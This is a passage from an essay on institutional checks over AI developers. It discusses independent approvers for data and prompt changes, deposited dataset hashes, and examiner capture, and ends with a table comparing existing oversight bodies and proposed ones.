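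Developers will not publish preference data so readily, but they could deposit a cryptographic hash of each dataset with an outside body. A hash is a short string that software computes from a file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different string. The hash reveals nothing useful about the 300 examples, but if investigators later asked for the dataset, they would notice if the company handed over a cleaned-up version. Depositing hashes would preserve evidence, though it would not prevent the change.

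Approvers can also be protected against dismissal. European privacy law forbids companies from telling their data protection officer how to do the job, or from dismissing or penalizing the officer for doing it. A similar rule could give approvers a fixed term and let only the board remove them early, for stated reasons.

Such protection is much weaker if the leader is willing to ignore it. American law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, an official who investigates waste and abuse inside a government agency. In January 2025, President Trump removed more than a dozen without that notice. A federal judge ruled in September that this was unlawful but did not reinstate them. The rule still made the removals a public dispute, which a chief executive preparing for a stock-market listing might want to avoid.

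### Captured examiners and the case for deciding inside

People who work inside a company for long may come to see things its way. The bank examiners whom Amodei cited as a precedent have had this problem. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York stationed Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs in 2011 and dismissed her the following year. She said her superiors had pressed her to change a critical finding about Goldman's conflict-of-interest policy. In 2014, *ProPublica* and *This American Life* published recordings she had made, in which supervisors seemed anxious not to upset the bank. The New York Fed denied dismissing her over her findings, and a court rejected her lawsuit on legal grounds. Whatever the reason for her dismissal, she had government authority and was still vulnerable to her managers' wish for good relations with the bank. METR and Apollo have less authority than she did, and they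 need the developers' permission to come back.

Rotating assessors regularly would help keep them independent, as would funding them from a source the developer does not control. The drawback of rotation is that each new assessor takes months to learn how the company works and leaves knowing some of its most valuable secrets.

Developers also have serious reasons for keeping decisions inside the company. Anthropic argues that the total risk from AI depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company might lose its ability to do safety research. Outside approvers may be poorly placed to weigh that possibility against the danger of a particular model, because people will blame them for a disaster but seldom for a delay, which gives them an incentive to refuse too often. Some of the relevant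 information could also help malicious users or competitors, and each additional person who has it could leak it.

These arguments are much stronger for releases than for individual edits, because holding back a frontier model for three months might change a company's position in the industry, while a two-day delay to 300 preference examples will not. The approver also does not need to know the company's strategy to ask where the examples came from. A developer could keep the final decision on releases with its leadership and still let someone outside the reporting line refuse a data change.

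The table compares existing checks with the options above. Google DeepMind's councils come from its 2025 framework. The last four rows are proposals, although xAI and others already publish some prompts.

| Check | Who appoints and removes | What they see | Stop or report | Single changes or releases | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | The company | Risk assessments and major contracts | Can withhold approval | Mainly models | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer |
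| Anthropic's board and Trust | Shareholders and the Trust choose directors | Risk Reports and briefings | Can refuse when the case relies on competitors' risks | Risk Reports | Shareholders, for the Trust's powers |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation's board | What staff and assessors bring to it | Can halt a release | Releases | The Foundation's board, within its agreements with state officials |
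| Google DeepMind's councils | Management | Plans for models that reach warning levels | Can withhold approval of a plan | Models | Management |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, but Anthropic controls access | Much of what an employee can | Report | Possibly both | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Their own organizations, with at least Transluce's staff subject to OpenAI's approval | Agreed models, records and tests | Report | Models and training runs | OpenAI, when it negotiates the next agreement |
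| Regulators under state and EU law | Governments | Frameworks and incident reports | Can fine; the EU can also restrict a model | Mostly neither | Lawmakers |
| Approver from another reporting line | The board | The change and its origin | Stop | Single changes | The board |
| Break-glass notice | The board, for the employee who investigates | Emergency overrides | Report | Single changes | Whoever controls the software, unless an outsider hosts it |
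| Published system prompts | Nobody | The published text | Report | Single prompt edits | The developer |
| Deposited dataset hashes | The outside body | Nothing until an investigation | Report | Whole datasets | The developer, but a missing deposit would show |
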